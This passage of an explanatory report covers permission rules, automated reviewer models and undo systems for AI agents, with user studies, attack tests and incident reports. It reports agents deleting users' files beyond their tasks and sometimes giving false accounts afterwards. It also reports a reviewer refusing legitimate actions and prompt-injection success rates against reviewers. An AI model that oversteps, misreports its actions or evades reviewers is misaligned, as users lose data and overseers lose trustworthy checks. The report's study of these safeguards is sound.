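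The model read only each tool's name, description and list of inputs, not the details of individual calls, so it couldn't distinguish a harmless use of a general-purpose tool from a dangerous one. Yan concludes that the system isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

### An experiment with rules that people wrote themselves

Yan also tested whether such rules protect people once translation errors are removed. In August 2026, 113 US residents who didn't work in software supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

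One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which let eight actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

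| Result | Approved every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95 percent confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the reviewer (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference wasn't reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Necessary actions nearly always went ahead in all three groups. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts, but the estimate of total time saved compared with approving every action was too uncertain to show a real difference.

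The participants didn't notice the weaker protection. They reported a high level of control in all three groups, with no reliable differences.

Yan first assigned people to the groups at random but later recruited extra participants only for the group with rules, which could have biased the comparison. But among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points.

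The comparison with the reviewer is also limited because the reviewer referred every case of overreach to the user and never had to block one itself. The experiment therefore compared three ways of bringing actions to people's attention, and it can't show how well a reviewer does when it decides alone.

### Why the rules protected people so poorly

The participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". An "ask" rule doesn't settle anything in advance, so the participants still had to make most decisions during the day.

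The 35 participants then faced 245 cases of overreach in total. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and the other 199 led to prompts. Participants approved 133 of these, or 67 percent, compared with 40 percent for the same actions among people who approved everything by hand and 46 percent among those with the reviewer.

| Overreach | Approved every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules, when asked |
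|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

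Yan didn't collect people's reasons, so the experiment can't explain why those with rules approved so much more. Part of the reason may be that those who objected most had already chosen "never" and got no prompt. That can't be the whole reason, because even counting the automatically blocked actions, 60 percent of the overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40 percent among people who approved everything by hand. Approval fatigue isn't an obvious explanation either, since the people with the most prompts refused the most overreach, though a session of about 11 minutes is too short to rule fatigue out over longer use. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel protected, or they took the prompt as a sign that the agent was behaving properly.

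Some of these actions may also not have been harmful. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't require it, but a participant who knowingly added travel insurance may have wanted it. Nearly everyone approved the airport call, but the pattern holds without it. For the other six actions, people with rules approved 61 percent of the prompts, compared with 32 percent among people asked to approve every action.

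Some people also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the day began, participants judged two examples from each category. They later approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they themselves had marked "never".

Choosing "ask" was still understandable. Three of the four categories mixed necessary actions with overreach, so "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride the task called for, and "allow" would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. When participants gave different answers to the two examples in a category, they chose "ask" for it in 53 of 66 cases. The exception was private information, which none of the day's tasks required, so "never" would not have blocked any necessary action. Participants couldn't have known this when they set the rule, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

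Whether "never" is the better choice depends partly on how well people refuse. Let $r$ be the share of actions in a category that the user doesn't want, $L$ the loss from each of those, and $g$ the benefit of each wanted action. Let $q$ be the chance that the user refuses an unwanted action when asked, and $c$ the cost of a prompt. If users always approve the actions they want, "never" is better than "ask" when

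$$(1-r)g < c + r(1-q)L$$

The left side is the benefit lost by blocking wanted actions, and the right side is the burden of the prompts plus the damage from mistaken approvals. Suppose $g$ and $L$ are equal and prompts are almost no burden. At the 33 percent refusal rate of the people who wrote rules, "never" is better once about 60 percent of a category's actions are unwanted. If each unwanted action does ten times as much damage as a wanted one does good, the threshold drops to 13 percent. This favours "never" for permanent deletions, especially as users can still delete files themselves.

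Narrower rules would avoid much of this dilemma. For the trip, "never spend money" is useless, but "pay cancellation fees of up to €100 and ask about anything else" lets the agent pay the fee and still stops it from making an unrelated purchase without asking. Yan suggests that a product could show people typical actions an "ask" rule would refer to them, so they know what they are choosing. Narrower rules would take longer to write, and no comparable experiment has yet shown that they would block more overreach.

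### How rules loosen in use

Strict rules may loosen over time. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules were very broad. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed any use of an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice.

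Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether those two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of active users with a practically unlimited rule is between 24 and 48 percent. The share of users who had created a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

In addition, 62 percent of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Both choices save interruptions immediately, while the lost protection matters only if something goes wrong later. Users who have stopped seeing prompts have little reason to tighten the settings.

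The figures come from an announcement in which Anthropic argues for replacing manual approval with an automated reviewer. They cover developers, who may be more willing than other people to switch off prompts, and they don't separate risky sessions from those inside a sandbox, where bypassing prompts can be sensible. Still, a product can't treat a rule as evidence of what its user wants now, because users probably created some of these rules just to dismiss a single prompt.

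Anthropic suspends the broadest allow rules while the automated reviewer is on, so that a rule that allows Python can't bypass it. Narrower rules still apply. The suspended rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Users can also add actions that the reviewer must never approve.

A product could also prevent the broad rules. Yan proposes that after repeated approvals, the system suggest a rule no wider than the pattern it has observed. For example, someone who keeps approving messages to the same colleague could allow those messages automatically and still get a prompt before the agent writes to anyone new. Accepting such a rule would take no more effort than pressing the present "don't ask again" button, and it would leave most of the limit in place.

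## Let a second model check each action

When an "ask" rule requires approval, a second model, the automated reviewer, can answer in the user's place. A user would get tired of checking every command in an overnight run, but the reviewer can check them all and leave the user only the few that are hard to decide.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a reviewer model reduces interruptions, using 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox covered 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user without the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Users can take three interruptions seriously far more easily than 720, though the proportions depend on the task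 and the sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues also say the reviewer should be a separate model, because training pushes the main agent to finish the task and it may treat an approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. In an example from Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The reviewer caught the mismatch, which a person answering their fiftieth prompt might have missed because the command did grant access to billing.

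### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code puts each tool call through a fixed order of checks, which Anthropic documents in detail. Leaving out some exceptions, it works like this:

1. The user's own rules apply first. A "never" rule blocks the call, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and an "allow" rule lets the call run, unless it is one of the very broad ones that auto mode suspends.
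2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder need no review, apart from changes to protected files such as Claude Code's own settings.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands and calls to outside services.
4. If the reviewer blocks a call, the agent receives the reason, usually just the name of a rule. It then looks for another way or asks the user.
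5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets ordinary approval prompts. Approving the prompted action starts auto mode again.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. The harness removes the agent's explanations and the results of its calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two reasons for this. An agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and a web page or file could contain malicious instructions. As a result, the reviewer can't check some facts. For the cancelled trip, it would receive the user's request and a command to delete a folder, but not the list of 14 files the agent had found there.

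The review has two stages. First, a quick filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the model checks the call again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real calls by its employees and 52 real cases of overreach.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Overreach let through |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

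At these rates, if an agent made 200 harmless calls, the quick filter alone would block 17 of them and the two stages together would block about one. But with both stages, the reviewer misses more than twice as much overreach. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic has also changed the reviewer's model since these tests.

The user can overrule some blocks but not others. Anthropic has "soft" rules against actions such as force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a codebase. A user can clear such a block by asking for the exact action, such as "force-push this branch", but not with a general request like "clean up the repo". By the same logic, an agent told to "cancel my trip" shouldn't permanently delete the trip folder unless the user also says "permanently delete the Lisbon folder".

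"Hard" rules block an action even if the user asks for it. The built-in rule blocks sending private code or secrets to an outside destination, and organisations can add more. To take a blocked action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

Some deletions go to the user instead of the reviewer. If the harness detects a command that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder, it prompts the user in the terminal and blocks the command if nobody answers within two minutes.

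A user can also set a limit in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The reviewer then blocks pushes until the user lifts the limit. But the harness shortens long conversations, which may remove the message, so Anthropic recommends a "never" rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

### From an option to the default

Auto mode started as an option. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* offered it as a research preview to customers on the Team plan. It became the default in stages during 2026:

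| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 14 August | New Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans start in auto mode. It remains optional for Enterprise customers and people who use Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider. |
| Between late August and mid-November | Auto mode becomes the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. |
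| Last week of October | Anthropic schedules it as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators are to get an email before their organisations switch. |

The middle date comes from the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which recorded the narrower default on 26 August and the wider one on 12 November. Users who had already saved another default mode keep it. Scripted runs with no user present start in manual mode, as do sessions at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data.

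The October change probably matters most to ordinary users. Programmers can often recover a file from version control, but someone using a Claude app with their mail and calendar can't take back a sent message. Anthropic based the August decision on tests of Claude Code and says the published data apply only to that product.

### How Auto-review in Codex differs

OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex's reviewer does the same job but steps in only when a request would otherwise go to the user, typically because an action needs to leave the sandbox.

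| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions other than reading and editing files in the project | Actions that go beyond the sandbox or otherwise need approval |
| Information available | User's messages, standing instructions and tool calls | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results, plus occasional read-only checks |
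| What the agent gets after a block | Usually the name of a rule | A written reason, and an instruction not to seek the same result another way |
| Limit on repeated blocks | Three in a row or 20 in a session, then prompts | Three in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, then the turn ends |
| How the user can overrule it | Ask for the exact action, or mark a blocked one for another try | Approve one retry, which the reviewer checks again and may refuse |
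| Default | On | Off in mid-2026 |

If the trip folder lies inside the area where Codex may write, Codex can delete it without any review, while Claude Code would normally send the same shell command to its reviewer. However, Codex's reviewer receives the results of earlier calls, so it is more likely to have information about what the folder contains, but it is also exposed to any malicious text in those results.

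OpenAI's reviewer stopped 90.3 percent of overreach in the company's tests on invented cases, and Anthropic's stopped 83 percent in tests on real ones, so the figures don't show which is better. Qwen Code, a coding agent, also has an automatic mode. Microsoft's Magentic-UI uses a second model only for uncertain actions such as clicks.

### Evidence from flagged sessions and outside tests

Anthropic's most direct evidence about harm comes from real Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026. The company took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

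At that level of severity or above, 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. The auto mode sessions had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

This is encouraging, but auto mode may not be the cause. It was still optional at the time, so users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and those who followed that advice would have put the most dangerous work in the manual group. Manual approval also did not always mean that a person had seen the action, since many users had rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Differences in session length could bias the comparison against auto mode, because it allows longer runs with more chances for something to go wrong.

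The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. In an invented example, 10 in every 100,000 sessions cause serious harm in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 159 of the manual sessions and 417 of the auto mode ones, including the 10 harmful ones in each, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode, so readers can't rule this out. A fairer comparison would assign the mode at random and count harm across all sessions.

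Results from outside tests vary widely. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to improve the reviewer, and the reviewer's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tried 720 attacks with malicious instructions, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Attacks succeeded 5.83 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

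Those figures are weak evidence of how well Anthropic's reviewer works, because only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded against recent Claude models without it. Auto-review made a more visible difference, since the attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol without it was 19.03 percent.

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test in August. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, security researcher Johann Rehberger succeeded in 60 to 80 percent of his attempts against auto mode, although he made only five with each setup. That is too few to establish a general rate, but his results show that zero successes in 720 attempts did not guarantee that other attempts would fail.

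Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he points out that it missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists malicious instructions. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

That seems the safer starting point, because an action the reviewer misses can then do less damage. It can also be used alongside automated review. OpenAI combines Auto-review with sandboxes, separate identities for agents and monitoring when it runs its own persistent agents.

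### When the reviewer has to guess what the user wanted

Anthropic examined cases of overreach that its reviewer had missed. In most, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to force-push. Anthropic hasn't found a change to the reviewer's instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

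The AmPermBench benchmark tests this weakness with 128 software tasks. Its requests have a clear goal but vague limits, such as asking for old files to be deleted without specifying whose. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it in April to test an early version of auto mode on 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of the 253 actions were file edits that never reached the reviewer. Among the 160 actions it did check, the reviewer let through 70.3 percent of those that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 31.9 percent of the legitimate ones.

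Ji and colleagues describe this as a stress test. They say it doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent because ordinary requests are usually clearer. In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks with newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The reviewers approved 54 percent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80 percent in Qwen Code and 93 percent in Codex.

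The reviewers also blocked many authorised actions. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46 percent of the out-of-scope actions and 37 percent of the authorised ones, so a block was weak evidence that an action was out of scope. Its decisions also varied between runs. When Yang and colleagues gave it the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, it allowed 13, then 10, then 16.

The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

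| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, before | After | Authorised actions blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stronger models didn't help in the same way. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with them. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused every request that reached the second stage, and the harness treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134.

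The added sentence helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with it, none of them attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But the limits were complete and correct because Yang and colleagues took them from the benchmark's answer key. Real users would have to think of the limits themselves.

An agent could get the missing limits by asking a question before it starts. But in auto mode, Anthropic encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This reduces interruptions when the request is clear, but discourages the easiest remedy for an unclear one. For the trip, asking the user once whether they still need the documents would be better than having a second model guess.

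Even when the user has set clear limits, a reviewer may approve an action that breaks one. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated authorisation low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. Of those, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, mostly on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. A user who has written "only my files" would expect the agent to leave a colleague's files alone, however small they are. The harness should treat an explicit limit as binding and use the risk rating only where the user hasn't set one.

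### Hidden reasons and unnoticed reviewers

When Claude Code's reviewer blocks an action, the user typically sees a label such as "Data Exfiltration". The user can look up the full rule, but the label doesn't explain why the rule applied to this action. A written reason would help more, though a model's explanation may not match what drove its decision. Reasons for approvals matter too. Yang and colleagues could work out why Codex had approved some out-of-scope actions only because the records included its reasons. For 10 of the 17 misses in one run, the complete reasons were missing, and the cause remains unknown.

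Users may not know that a reviewer is there. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, someone who saw Auto-review in their usage statistics asked what it did and whether they could disable it. Michael and Roesner found a reviewer making decisions in the Claude chatbot behind a setting called "Needs approval".

Claude Code is more open about this. It shows a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode by default, and the terminal's status bar then reads "auto mode on". That label is enough for users who read the notice, but others can't tell from it that a model is approving actions. They are unlikely to notice on their own, since participants in Yan's experiment felt equally in control with and without a reviewer.

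### What the interface should show

For the cancelled trip, an interface could tell the user about the reviewer as follows. The wording is invented.

| What the user needs to know | What the interface shows |
|---|---|
| The reviewer is on | "A model is approving actions for you. It can make mistakes." |
| Some actions skip it | "Changes inside your Trips folder run without a check." |
| It blocked something | "Blocked: permanent deletion of 14 files in the Lisbon folder." |
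| Why | "You asked to cancel the trip. You didn't ask to delete its documents." |
| What the agent did next | "The agent left the folder where it was." |
| How to change this | "Ask me before deleting files" or "Ask me about everything" |

As with approval prompts, the harness should fill in the facts, such as the number of files. The interface should also show whether the reviewer judged an action dangerous or failed to give a usable answer. Claude Code stops the action in both cases and shows a different message when the reviewer gives no usable answer. However, it leaves those actions out of its list of recent denials, where a user would probably look for them.

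Most entries in such a list may be false alarms. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 calls are dangerous. At Anthropic's measured rates, the reviewer would block about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless calls. Users who keep seeing mistaken blocks could start pressing "retry" out of habit, as they do with approval prompts. Each entry therefore needs enough detail for the user to tell whether the blocked call was dangerous.

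Users should be able to require their own approval for some actions without turning the reviewer off. In Claude Code, "ask" rules still bring up a prompt in auto mode, so a user can leave routine commands to the reviewer and still approve every deletion the rules cover. If the user switches to manual approval while the reviewer is checking an action, the switch should apply to that action too. Claude Code does this by discarding the reviewer's answer and asking the user instead.

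## Let the agent act and make its actions reversible

Users approve some bad actions, and automated reviewers let others through. If the user can undo an action, neither mistake has to do much damage. When the agent moves a file to the wrong folder, the user loses only the time it takes to move it back, whoever allowed the move. The user can also judge what the agent did, which is easier than judging a command before it runs.

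But undo works only if someone notices the mistake in time and the reversal succeeds. Let $u$ be the cost of undoing a mistake, $L$ the loss if it stays, and $d$ the chance that both conditions hold. The expected loss from a mistake is then

$$du + (1-d)L$$

In the trip example, moving the folder to the trash without a prompt saves time only if fewer than about one mistaken removal in 2,400 goes unnoticed until the trash is emptied. Restoring the folder from the trash takes half a minute, but losing it for good sets the user back 300 minutes. If one mistake in 100 goes unnoticed, the expected time lost per mistake rises from 0.5 to 3.5 minutes. With a 40 percent chance that the user objects to the removal, that comes to 1.4 minutes per removal, over five times as long as asking takes. The trash therefore has to keep the folder until the user would notice it was missing, which for receipts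 may be at the next expense claim.

### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions by how much of their effect on the world the agent can undo.

| Class | What reversal involves | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Nothing to reverse | Reading a file, fetching a web page |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
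| Compensable | Another action leads to an acceptable state, at a cost | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data |

A more capable model can't make an action it has already taken easier to reverse. Zhai and colleagues write, "A better planner cannot unsend an email that has already been delivered." Different tools can help, for instance if a hotel adds a way to reinstate a cancelled booking. Leaving the irreversible steps until last can also help.

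Exact reversal is harder than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for it:

- Something must have recorded the earlier state in full.
- The person or agent undoing the action must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the change.

Moving a calendar entry usually meets the first two conditions. It fails the third if the other guests got a notice, although Waghmare and Sufi ignore incidental notices like this when they classify a tool.

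The two papers disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended message to an outsider in their most severe class, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. Either can be right, depending on the email's content. A correction largely repairs a mistaken message that a trip is cancelled, but it can't undo the disclosure of passwords in an attachment. A harness that can't assess the content should use the stricter class.

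Even people who know the definitions can classify the same tool differently. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools, and Sufi then rated 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Only 75 ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were more severe. The differences came partly from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. A fixed label on a "delete file" tool can't establish whether a deletion is reversible, because that depends on whether a backup exists.

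Many MCP tools already carry simple hints, such as whether they are read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints to their own classes and got a different result for 118 of 481 tools. The hints can't express "reversible at a cost", the class that covers most bookings.

### Undoing the cancelled trip

Suppose the agent cancelled the booking, moved the meeting, emailed the colleague and put the folder in the trash, and the user wants all of it back. The usual rule is to reverse the last action first, since later actions may depend on earlier ones. That would put the email second, so the colleague would hear that the trip is on again before the user has a room. A better order is:

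| Order | Action to reverse | Class | Why at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Folder moved to the trash | Reversible until the trash is empty | It holds the confirmation needed to dispute the fee |
| 2 | Hotel cancellation | Compensable if a room is left | It is the least certain, and the rest depends on it |
| 3 | Calendar entry moved | Reversible, apart from the notice | The new booking settles the date |
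| 4 | Email to the colleague | Compensable at best | The correction is itself impossible to recall |

If the hotel takes hours to answer, the user might still warn the colleague not to give the slot away.

The user often wants to change only part of the task. Zhai and colleagues propose that the agent find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, go back to just before it, and continue from there. If the user meant to postpone the trip, the agent goes back to just before the cancellation. If the user objects only to the email, the agent can keep the cancellation and the calendar change.

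In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this rule gave results about as good as starting over, which wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps. But the rule reverses everything after the conflict, including actions the user still wants. The agent might return the meeting to its old time and then move it again, sending the guests two more notices. The published algorithm also reverses the earliest steps first, which can fail if a later step depends on an earlier one.

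### The Antigravity deletion and 289 other reports

On 27 November 2025, Google's coding agent Antigravity tried to clear a project's cache and ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, according to AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026). The command deletes everything on the D drive without asking for confirmation. The user was building a program to sort his photos. He had switched on Turbo mode, which let the agent run commands without his input, as The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports. The deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin and he couldn't recover the files from the drive, but he had most of them on another drive.

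Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The researchers left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

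Of the reports, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers traced the causes to three places, and many reports had more than one cause.

| Cause | Reports | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), malicious instructions in files or pages (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Failed guardrails (147), policies too rigid for the task (130) |
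| User | 105 | Automatic approval (80), prompts that didn't reveal a command's effect (31) |

In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because "~" refers to the home folder on the command line. In another, Claude Cowork copied 110 legal documents from iCloud but got only empty placeholder files, then deleted the originals. Because an agent's copies can fail like this, they can't replace backups made by the harness.

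The researchers analysed the consequences in the 207 reports of harm or attacks. Among cases with a known outcome, 40 percent were unrecoverable (23 percent total loss, 17 percent partial loss), 29 percent took substantial effort to repair, and 31 percent were easy to repair. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 percent of cases, acknowledged the harm in 21 percent, and gave a false account, such as invented recovery steps, in 11 percent.

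Where the timing was known, users noticed the harm immediately in 83 percent of cases, so many could have used an undo button. But people can't report damage they never notice, which inflates that figure. The 40 percent is probably too high for agents' mistakes in general, since people rarely write about a file they restored in a minute. The collection also seems to count the Antigravity deletion twice, although Zhong and colleagues meant to exclude duplicates.

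Undo would not have helped in the 17 percent of the 207 reports that involved leaked secrets, because an attacker who has seen a password still knows it after the agent's action is reversed.

### Staging and snapshots in YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues then built YoloFS, a filesystem for Linux that keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files. It takes its name from "YOLO mode", in which an agent runs without approvals. A session works like this:

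1. The agent sees what looks like the normal disk. When it writes to a file, the new contents go to a separate store. When it deletes one, YoloFS only marks the file as absent in the agent's view.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that changed.
3. If the changes look wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned version in case the return was itself a mistake.
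4. If a command tries to open a file outside the permitted area, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user. The user can allow or refuse that one access, or set a rule for the location.
5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent can't do either.

The fourth step covers actions that undo can't reverse. For example, YoloFS has to stop a malicious package before it reads the user's login key. The user doesn't need a complete policy at the start, because permissions can widen or narrow as the work requires.

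Staging also avoids some weaknesses of Git, the version control system most programmers use. Git doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, and 42 percent of the reported harm reached beyond the project. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder. In one report, an agent deleted that folder, which held more than 76 commits that existed nowhere else.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it. In the other three it accepted the changes, but they stayed staged, so the real files were intact.

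Those three depend on the user's review, but no people took part in the test. In one, a script copied the source folder to a new location and deleted the original. Claude noted the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment, and a user skimming the list could easily do the same. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code each. In a separate speed test, YoloFS took only 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files, but no user could review a list that long.

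On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99 percent of the time with YoloFS and 98 percent without it. YoloFS reduced user interactions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex also needed 0.4 and completed every task, so YoloFS reduced interactions compared with Claude Code alone but not compared with Codex.

### Returning an agent to a checkpoint

Restoring files isn't always enough to put an agent back on track, because its context still contains the conclusions that led it astray. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, therefore save both together. Each checkpoint $d_t$ is a pair

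$$d_t = (c_t, s_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the agent's context and $s_t$ the state of its working folder just before the model's next decision. An agent that gets stuck chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note on what it has learned. The system restores the context and the files, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

The researchers tested this on 82 long engineering tasks. They also removed one part at a time:

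| Version, using GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Never goes back | 62.2% |
| Restores context and files, and keeps a note | 87.8% |
| Doesn't restore files | 43.9% |
| Doesn't restore context | 65.9% |
| Doesn't keep a note | 51.2% |

Restoring only half the state can be worse than restoring nothing. If the agent's context is restored but the files aren't, the agent works from an outdated description of the files. Without a note about its earlier mistake, the agent may repeat it.

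One task shows why restoring a saved copy is better than attempting a repair. The agent had to preserve six deliberately malformed image files, but a wrong setting overwrote them. An agent that couldn't go back made new malformed files that triggered the right errors but didn't match the originals, and it failed the task. The agent with AgentRewind restored the originals and kept its earlier useful work.

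In these tests, a checker showed the agent what was still wrong after each submission. When a user organises a trip, the agent has no such checker, so it might never detect that it should go back. Zhuang and colleagues also restore only the working folder and do not undo the effects of requests to other services.

Some failures also require a new plan, so restoring an earlier state isn't enough. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. They attributed 56 to a faulty plan or policy, which the agent would follow again after being restored. AgentRewind's note is meant to prevent this, but it can help only if the agent has worked out what went wrong.

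Restoring an earlier version of a file can also destroy other people's work. If the agent edits a shared document at noon and a colleague adds a paragraph at one, restoring the version from before noon removes the colleague's paragraph. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this in controlled tests. Merging the versions kept both sets of edits when they were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. A safe undo button should therefore check whether the file has changed since the agent's edit before restoring all of it.

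### Compensating transactions

Other services rarely let an agent restore a checkpoint, so it has to reverse its actions one at a time. Database researchers worked out a method for this in 1987, which they called a saga. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga breaks one long transaction into smaller ones and gives each a compensating operation. If steps $T_1$ to $T_k$ succeed and the next one fails, the system runs the compensating operations in reverse:

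$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_k, C_k, \ldots, C_2, C_1$$

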